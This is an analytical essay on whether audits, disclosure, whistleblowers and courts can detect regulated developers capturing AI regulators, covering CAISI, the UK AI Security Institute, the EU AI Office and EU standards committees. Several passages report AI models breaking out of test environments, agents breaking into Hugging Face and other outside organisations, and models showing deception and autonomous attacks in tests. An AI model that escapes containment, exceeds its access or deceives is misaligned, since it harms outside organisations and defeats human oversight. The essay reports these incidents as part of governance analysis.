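# Accountability gaps in AI governance: whether existing checks can detect and correct capture by regulated developers

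## Regulatory capture and how it can reinforce itself

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Economists and political scientists developed the idea while studying American railways, airlines, trucking and oil. Later writers applied it to banking, drug approval, offshore drilling and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

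AI regulators need an unusual amount of help from the companies they oversee. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold the models and much of the expertise needed to test them. Public bodies such as the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the European Commission's AI Office therefore rely in part on access, methods and knowledge that developers supply. If that help biases the tests, it may also bias the evidence needed to detect the problem.

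### What counts as capture

Most accounts of regulatory capture begin with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and serves primarily to benefit it. The state can tax, prohibit and compel, and an industry may want four things from those powers: cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that weaken substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy would soon attract new entrants to share it. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive.

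Stigler argued that democracies can fail to vote such schemes down because citizens cannot vote on every issue separately and so give their representatives wide discretion. Small groups with a lot at stake then have an advantage over the public, whose losses are spread across many people. Engstrom (2013) describes this classic version of capture as a structural problem that arises from groups' unequal stakes and unequal ability to organise.

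Stigler also tested the theory on data from the early 1930s, when every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits a contest between farmers and railways. But a legislature that cared only about its highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, and correlations like these cannot show who influenced whom.

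Stigler's article has become the standard citation for regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later put overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's model, has also moved to a less absolute position. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. The American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective is one example, because established firms can bear the cost more easily than small innovators.

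Later economists asked how firms influence officials. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed that work, with an emphasis on utilities. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* paraphrases his definition as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities meant to supervise them. The review centres on a three-tier model in the spirit of the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. In the basic version, a legislature sets the terms for a firm but cannot observe the firm's true costs, while a regulator sometimes can. A low-cost firm gains if the legislature keeps believing that its costs are high, so it has a reason to reward the regulator for silence and thereby control what the legislature learns. Dal Bó also covers revolving doors (the movement of staff between agency and industry), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure.

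Carpenter and Moss (2014) give the strictest definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say it has occurred only when regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore set out a contestable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move. Showing that the industry benefited proves little, since nearly every rule benefits somebody, and showing that it had a motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of industry action incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct American airline regulator whose record they think comes closest to meeting the standard.

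Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and agency replaced entirely. Capture can loosen rules as well as add them. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get rules or enforcement weakened below what the law intended or the public interest requires. Stigler worried about incumbents using the state to shut out competitors, but Carpenter and Moss think most of the recent alarm has been about corrosive capture.

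### Money, information and culture

Traditional theories attribute capture to material self-interest. Bribery is the crude form, but more often an agency depends on the industry for its funding, a legislator whom the firms support pressures the agency, or an official hopes for a better-paid job in the industry. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives the example of the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking regulator that was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised and seems to have courted them by promising lax treatment.

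Information can have the same effect on officials who want nothing from the industry. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution and toxic substances. American law requires an agency to consider everything that participants submit and does not limit how much they can send. Well-funded companies send large volumes of comments, technical appendices, follow-up memoranda and petitions for reconsideration. Public interest groups run out of money and specialists and drop out, sometimes halfway through. The agency is left with a lopsided record and faces the threat of litigation mostly from one side. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

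She is concerned with regulators receiving too much information. AI regulators may just as easily have too little, because companies hold the relevant facts. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) describes how an agency acting in good faith may depend on regulated firms for information and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". For AI, information capture should be defined broadly enough to include both agencies overwhelmed by what the industry sends and agencies that cannot get the facts anywhere else.

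Kwak adds a third channel, which he calls cultural capture. Officials lean towards the views of people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, Swiss officer trainees randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders. In another, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, received better offers in a bargaining game. His evidence from regulation is thinner and more anecdotal. At a large bank in 2010, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. The person, who worked for the agency that regulated the bank, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

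None of the experiments tested regulators making policy, and Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided an outcome. He repeats this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), noting that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause. But he also makes a prediction relevant to AI, that cultural influence should be stronger where the issue is more complex and the agency has less capacity to work through it, because officials who cannot settle a technical dispute on its merits rely on the people they trust.

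### Expertise from interested parties

Companies know things that regulators need, and trying to persuade an official with argument and evidence is an ordinary part of government, so not all industry advice is capture. But the people with this expertise also tend to have a stake in what the regulator decides.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early blueprint for AI regulation, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. It also recommended that developers assess their models for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts examine them. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the longer list included a Microsoft employee. The paper's argument that self-regulation would probably not be enough could count against a suspicion of capture, but someone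 following Stigler could answer that licensing is exactly the kind of barrier an incumbent would want, and the text is compatible with both readings.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours private governance of AI, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI regulation. The theory is named after the bootleggers who profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales and the Baptists who supported the bans on principle. The institute argues that sincere safety advocates make the moral case for rules whose costs fall hardest on small competitors, to the benefit of large developers. Legislators cannot easily object because they rely on the same developers to explain the technology. This account coherently explains developers' motive and opportunity, but it does not show that any developer deliberately shifted a particular rule against the public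 interest, which Carpenter and Moss would require as evidence of capture.

The disagreement affects whether legislatures should pass AI-specific laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, counts capture among the reasons to avoid them and leave most problems to general doctrines such as tort and contract. R Street prefers voluntary standards and insurance. Doing without AI regulation would make sense if strong capture were inevitable, but if capture is likely to be weak, the public would lose flawed rules that still do some good. Under either alternative, courts and insurers, like regulators, may have to ask a developer how its model behaves.

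A workable way to distinguish expertise from capture is by whether the regulator can check the advice it receives. Suppose a developer recommends a test and the agency adopts it. The developer has contributed expertise if the agency could have discovered that the test was poor, and had rival advice and the staff to weigh it. But if the agency had no way of finding out, it has handed over part of its judgement, even if the advice was good.

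### The recursive loop

That loss of judgement can feed on itself. An evaluation, in AI governance, is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. When a regulator lacks the capacity to evaluate models alone, influence can pass through four steps:

1. A developer supplies access to its model, a testing method, or staff who know how to run the test.
2. The regulator builds its own evaluation on what it has received, and the evaluation takes over the blind spots.
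3. The results become the evidence for the next rule, standard or threshold.
4. Reviewers who want to know whether the regulator did its job judge it by the same results.

"Recursive capture" is a working label for this loop and not an established term. The loop needs no bad faith from anyone.

In a hypothetical case, a public institute wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur produce a biological weapon. The developer offers two weeks of access and the set of questions that its own safety team uses. Those questions date from when models were weaker. They test whether the model will state dangerous facts, but not whether it can coach someone through a failed experiment over several days. The model scores low, and the institute reports the score accurately. A year later, the ministry exempts models below that score from further review. When a parliamentary auditor asks whether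 the institute has been diligent, the institute presents its test results, which agree with the official threshold. The model's ability to coach remains untested, even though everyone involved has been honest.

The loop described so far explains how a mistake in a test survives, but it amounts to capture only if the mistakes tend to favor the developer. A bad test could also exaggerate the danger and harm the developer. Incentives give a reason to expect the mistakes to favor it. A company that sees a test overstate its product's risk has a strong incentive to complain and the technical knowledge to do so effectively. When a test understates the risk, the company may never notice, and it gains little by speaking up. Over repeated rounds, these complaints remove the errors that hurt the developer and leave a set of tests that favors it. This argument from incentives still needs evidence from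 actual regulators.

Carpenter and Moss would not call the honest version capture, because nobody intended it. Kwak likewise concedes that cultural capture need not be capture in their strict sense. Their caution is useful for assigning blame, but intent matters less when designing a remedy. Punishing a bribe may stop bribery, but no punishment will supply the test that the institute in the example did not know it lacked. Evidence that reaches reviewers by another route breaks the loop, such as an accident, an academic's experiment, a leak, or a test that the developer had no part in designing.

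### Four checks on one body of evidence

Governments already have ways to obtain such evidence. Disclosure rules require developers or regulators to publish or file information that others can examine. In an audit, someone outside the firm's management compares its systems, records or conduct with a standard. Whistleblowers reveal what their organisation has kept to itself, ideally with legal protection from retaliation. Through judicial review, courts can decide whether a public body acted lawfully and, in some cases, overturn its actions.

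Each existing check may achieve detection, correction, both or neither. Detection means producing credible evidence of capture, while correction means changing the captured decision, rule or institution. Bagley explains why detection does not bring about correction. Ending capture takes political will as well as good information, and political will is scarce because voters rarely reward a legislator for reorganising an agency they have never heard of, while the industry that benefits will fight to keep things as they are.

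To judge any check, it helps to ask what evidence it can obtain, who can start it, what it can order, and whether the regulated firm controls any of these.

Bagley describes two American watchdogs that could each miss regulatory capture. The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, has a reputation for careful, non-partisan work. But it usually starts an inquiry at the request of a congressional committee, whose members may themselves be under the industry's influence. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can see almost any document their agency holds and question its staff. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department's inspector general had already reported improper contacts between the oil industry and the officials who regulated offshore drilling. But inspectors general mainly look for fraud, waste and abuse,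 and an agency that sincerely trusts a poor test has committed none of these. In AI, even full access to an agency's files is of little use if the decisive records are on a developer's servers.

Bagley proposed a new investigative body inside the executive branch solely to look for capture. It would monitor and report but have no power to act on its findings, so he wanted Congress to set up separate mechanisms to force a response. His design deliberately separates detection from correction, and it would fail if either were missing.

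Having several checks sounds reassuring, and under the right conditions it is. Take an illustrative calculation, with numbers chosen for simplicity and not measured anywhere. Four checks work independently, and each detects an existing case of capture half the time. All four miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.5)^4 ≈ 94%.

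Now suppose that all four need the same source of evidence, say a developer's internal test records, and that this source is missing or distorted 60% of the time. When it is, all four fail together. When it is sound, they perform as before. The chance of detection becomes

0.4 × 0.94 ≈ 38%.

That is worse than a single check with its own reliable evidence, which would succeed 50% of the time. A fifth check of the same kind would raise the figure to only about 39%, and no number of them could raise it above 40%, the share of cases in which the evidence is sound. Adding one check that draws on a separate source and works half the time would raise it to about 69%.

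A clean result is also weaker evidence when the checks rely on the same source. If one agency in five is captured and the checks never raise a false alarm, four independent checks that find nothing lower the chance that an agency is captured from 20% to about 1.5%. If all four rely on the same doubtful source, the chance falls only to about 13.5%, even though the two clean results look identical from the outside.

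Real checks will fall between these extremes. A whistleblower may hold documents that no disclosure rule covers, and an auditor may run new tests instead of reviewing old ones. Such checks add more protection the more often they uncover evidence that the developer did not select.

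## How government evaluators depend on the developers they test

A government testing body could provide evidence not selected by developers, but it would need money, staff, computing power, access to models, sound methods and permission to publish. The leading candidates are the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI; its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute; and the European Commission's AI Office. The American and British bodies test models by agreement with developers. The AI Office has had legal powers to insist on access since August 2026, but has not yet used the strongest of these powers.

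| What testing requires | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress and the administration | British government | EU budget |
| Staff | Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | British government | European Commission |
| Computing power | Developers, when a model runs on their servers | Developers, when a model runs on their servers; the state, for the institute's own experiments | Developers, when a model runs on their servers |
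| Access to models | Developers, by agreement | Developers, by agreement | The Commission, which can demand it by law |
| Methods | CAISSI; security agencies for classified cyber tests | The institute, partly with foreign counterparts | The Commission, which can appoint outside experts |
| Permission to publish | The administration | British government | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |

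### Access by agreement in the United States

The US government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

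The agreements allow the centre to test models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A public model may refuse to help with a cyberattack it is able to carry out, and testers who see only refusals learn little about that ability. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

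The agreements give the government knowledge it would otherwise lack, since hardly anyone outside a developer could get this kind of access. But each developer chose whether to sign. NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary, and its announcement mentions no penalty for a company that limits its cooperation. Once CAISI has a model, it can measure what the model can do, but it will find it harder to learn whether the developer has a stronger one or whether customers will get the version it tested. The centre is also industry's main point of contact in the government, so the same small staff must keep developers willing to cooperate and report on their products.

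An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up another voluntary route. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes. The order does give the government control of one test, a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains. Because the benchmarking process is classified,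 outsiders cannot examine it for blind spots.

The White House finalised its wider framework for testing AI models in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, had already gone through it with officials at a closed meeting on 4 August. The White House confirmed that only the companies attending would receive the details, according to 高's report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026).

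Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported almost immediately, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that the reviews would exempt open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had used an alliance that promotes open models to oppose early model restrictions. The exemption gave these companies something they wanted, but left OpenAI and Anthropic facing reviews that some competitors would avoid. Developers with different products want different rules, so it is hard to say that the industry as a whole captured this rule.

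Twenty-eight organisations asked President Trump in September to publish the framework. They included the consumer group Public Citizen, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, and the R Street Institute, which otherwise prefers private governance of AI. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), they accepted that parts might need to stay secret but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The letter offers no example of this happening. To prove it, an outsider would have to compare drafts and find out who asked for each change, and only the government and the companies have those records.

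Although participation is called voluntary, developers may also find it hard to refuse. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access one partner at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the arrangement amounts to soft compliance, because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The government can evidently stop a release, but it still needs the developer's help to find out what a model does. Without that help, it may block a safe model or miss a dangerous one.

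### Money, leadership and the White House

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has lost staff (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

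The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, nobody outside the government can compare CAISI's results with a developer's claims, or check after an accident what the tests missed.

Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about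 six months before. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but both suggest that the White House is becoming more involved in running the centre.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said the reason for the move was that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and the centre's leaders should be nearer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

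The reply is partly convincing, because a centre with $10 million and no permanent director has little independence to lose, and a larger budget could buy the expertise to challenge a developer's account of its own model. But an extra $10 million would not help the public much if the results stayed unpublished. The critics have not identified a finding that the White House changed. Their strongest evidence is the halt in publishing, which has other possible explanations, such as staff departures or a shift towards classified work.

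CAISI still needs developers for access to their unreleased models, and it now seems to need the White House's approval as well. The White House in turn defers to developers on at least some questions. One of its officials told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that companies have the most expertise in AI and that the top developers "need to come to a consensus on what they want". A developer that wants a lenient test might therefore find it easier to persuade the president's advisers than CAISI's technical staff. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI show that the advisers do not always side with developers. But an evaluator's position is less secure when the officials above it can move from strictness to leniency and back within a few months.

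OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which a company that simply wanted weak oversight would have little reason to do. OpenAI may still have a commercial motive, because it also wants a national standard to replace state AI safety laws, and a respected federal tester would strengthen the case for one. Whatever OpenAI's motive, more money would make CAISI less dependent on developers, provided the money came from Congress and no developer could influence how CAISI spent it.

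### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a broader set of promises. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named with the president's preferred term for AI. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

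Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies promised for their frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
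3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

All four layers report to the company's own board, and none requires a report to CAISSI, Congress or the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements, and no court or agency can enforce it. His administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. If a signatory skipped the third layer or chose an undemanding auditor, the public might learn of it only from the company, the auditor or a leak.

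The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become laws or regulations. Developers would then be writing practices that could become the next rule, as in the recursive loop. Much would depend on who else joined those meetings and whether a legislature tested the practices before adopting them. No rule has come out of the accord so far.

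David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Start-up founders and venture capitalists at a San Francisco technology event welcomed the hands-off approach (KQED, 2026, *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*), but their approval alone is not evidence of capture.

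### People who move between evaluators and developers

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The British institute hired its research director, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Private evaluators also hire from developers. Curi notes that an Anthropic employee left to join METR, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Curi also notes that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Christiano. METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended.

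Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been close-knit and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be, and few people have trained one outside the companies. If a government refused to hire people from these companies, it would have fewer conflicts of interest, but its tests would be worse.

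Loyalty to former colleagues, which Kwak would call cultural capture, or the hope of a job with a developer could still sway an evaluator. None of the job moves Curi describes proves that either did. A regulator could reduce the risk by temporarily barring evaluators from testing a former employer's models, but this would be difficult for a body as small as CAISSI, where excluding one specialist could leave nobody to run the test.

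### A larger budget in Britain, and shared methods

The AI Security Institute is a rough comparison, since it has about eight times CAISSI's funding but a similar kind of access. The British government set it up in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator, and it relies on developers to let it test their models voluntarily. The government also promised it priority use of public supercomputers, which help with its own experiments and with open models. But the institute cannot use them to run a closed model while the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own servers.

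The institute has published unwelcome results. Shortly before the August meeting at the White House, it released tests in which leading models showed deception and autonomous attacks of a kind not seen before, according to 高. At about that time, Congress was asking why CAISSI had gone quiet. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access can therefore sometimes publish unwelcome findings, but a developer unhappy with one report could offer less time or a more restricted model for the next.

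Public evaluators have tried to make up for limited resources by sharing methods. The institute belongs to a network with counterparts in the United States, the European Union and seven other countries. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, and capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Elicitation is particularly prone to error because an evaluator will underestimate a model if the developer knows a better way to prompt it or equip it with tools and the evaluator does not. The French member of the network has published advice on what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are all limited.

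Industry leaders attended the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, though there is no sign that they wrote the guidance. Using the same methods lets the institutes check each other's results. These checks should expose careless mistakes but not a weakness in the methods, because all ten members would share it.

Curi reports that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models by their scores in coding and mathematics. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, said that many evaluations do not measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen evaluates AI for its clients and so benefits from criticism of existing tests, but his claims are specific enough for other evaluators to check. A related problem is developers' influence over formal technical standards, including the harmonised standards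 that support the AI Act.

### The AI Office's power to insist

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not have to rely on developers' goodwill. It first requests documents or information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether a company has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission can then order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

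Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company also risks a fine if it refuses access or gives misleading answers, so the office does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before punishing its developer for obstructing a test. CAISI has no comparable power under its agreements.

The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 people in the office, but that included lawyers, economists and policy officials, so fewer could test a frontier model. A scientific panel of outside experts adds some capacity. The Act requires its members to be independent of AI providers and lets the panel send the office a formal alert about a model, which can lead to an evaluation. People outside both the Commission and the companies can therefore prompt an inquiry, though the Commission selects the panel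 and decides how to respond. The office is part of the Commission, so it too answers to politicians.

The AI Office's first enforcement work followed security incidents reported by two developers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape,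 and also external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

This clearly improves on an agreement that a developer can interpret as it likes. The office decided for itself that it had not learned enough, and it had a legal means of asking again. But it is still asking companies to describe their own conduct in incidents that they disclosed themselves. To produce its own evidence, it would have to use its power to evaluate models.

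The office's power to act on these incidents is disputed. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore does not cover them. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

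The Act's wording gives each side some support. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent that escapes by accident. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market, since the exemption applies only before a model reaches the market.

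The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. If the Commission imposes a fine, the companies can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If the courts sided with the companies on the research exemption, the AI Office could still investigate the models that developers sell, but it would have much less power over the internal testing in which these agents escaped.

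## How developers shape technical standards for AI

Companies help write the technical standards that define what much of the EU AI Act requires in practice. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and firms that follow it are legally presumed to comply once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Its drafters settle questions that legislators left open, and regulators usually start from those answers when they check a company.

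### From a legal duty to a test

The Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing and public benefits. One duty is to train them on data that is sufficiently representative. The Act does not define how representative is enough, or how a company should measure it. A standard supplies the answer in six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies.
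2. Experts on JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that the two organisations set up in 2021, draft the standard in working groups.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. Their national members then normally hold a formal vote.
4. Commission officials compare the finished standard with the Act and with the original request.
5. If they approve it, the Commission publishes the reference and the presumption of compliance takes effect.
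6. A provider applies the standard to its own system. For most high-risk systems, no outside body checks the result.

The provider also holds the data for that last step, so even a well-drafted test depends on what the provider chooses to measure and record. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, said a company can complete every step a standard lists for finding and correcting bias in a dataset and still sell a system that discriminates. His comments appear in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, accepted that standards tend to cover processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

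The committee has fallen well behind schedule. The Commission made its request in May 2023. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, gave August 2025 as the target and reported that the work would probably run into 2026. A timeline from the Council of the European Union gives an earlier first deadline, April 2025. A second request moved it to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028 because of the delay.

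To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft standard could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. Comments made during the enquiry would then be held for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary. It disadvantages outsiders more than insiders, because a company with staff in the working group can object while the text is still changing. A consumer group without a seat first sees the draft at the enquiry, and any flaw it finds then may remain in the first version when that takes effect.

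Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of stalling so that the work would stay with international bodies, where those companies have more influence. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the size of the task and to heated arguments among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules. Both explanations could be true, but nobody has published evidence of deliberate delay.

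Whatever its cause, the delay gives providers more influence. Just Security argues that without a standard, a provider has to decide what counts as enough accuracy or human review. When someone later complains, courts and regulators will look at the provider's own documents, which may become the working definition of the duty. The provider also runs the risk that a court may reject its definition. But for now, the company alone answers questions that a committee including some trade unionists and consumer advocates would have debated.

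### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

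The European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In the questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not say how many members had answered or whether self-employed consultants counted as independents. A year before this reply, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

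Both counts could be roughly right. The Commission has said there are more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would make up 39%, and the campaigners would have missed 57 members. Industry would have a majority if at least 23 of those 57 also worked for companies or consultancies. Searching LinkedIn may well overstate industry's share, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work.

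The number of participants is a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing much the same opinion from people representing seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to disclose which clients pay them.

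Companies are also well placed in the national delegations, which hold the votes. Industry filled 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch AI committee, while the British committee had two civil society members out of 89. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. This gives them a prominent part in the discussions that produce each delegation's position, but they must present the position their national committee agreed, so Microsoft does not gain three votes.

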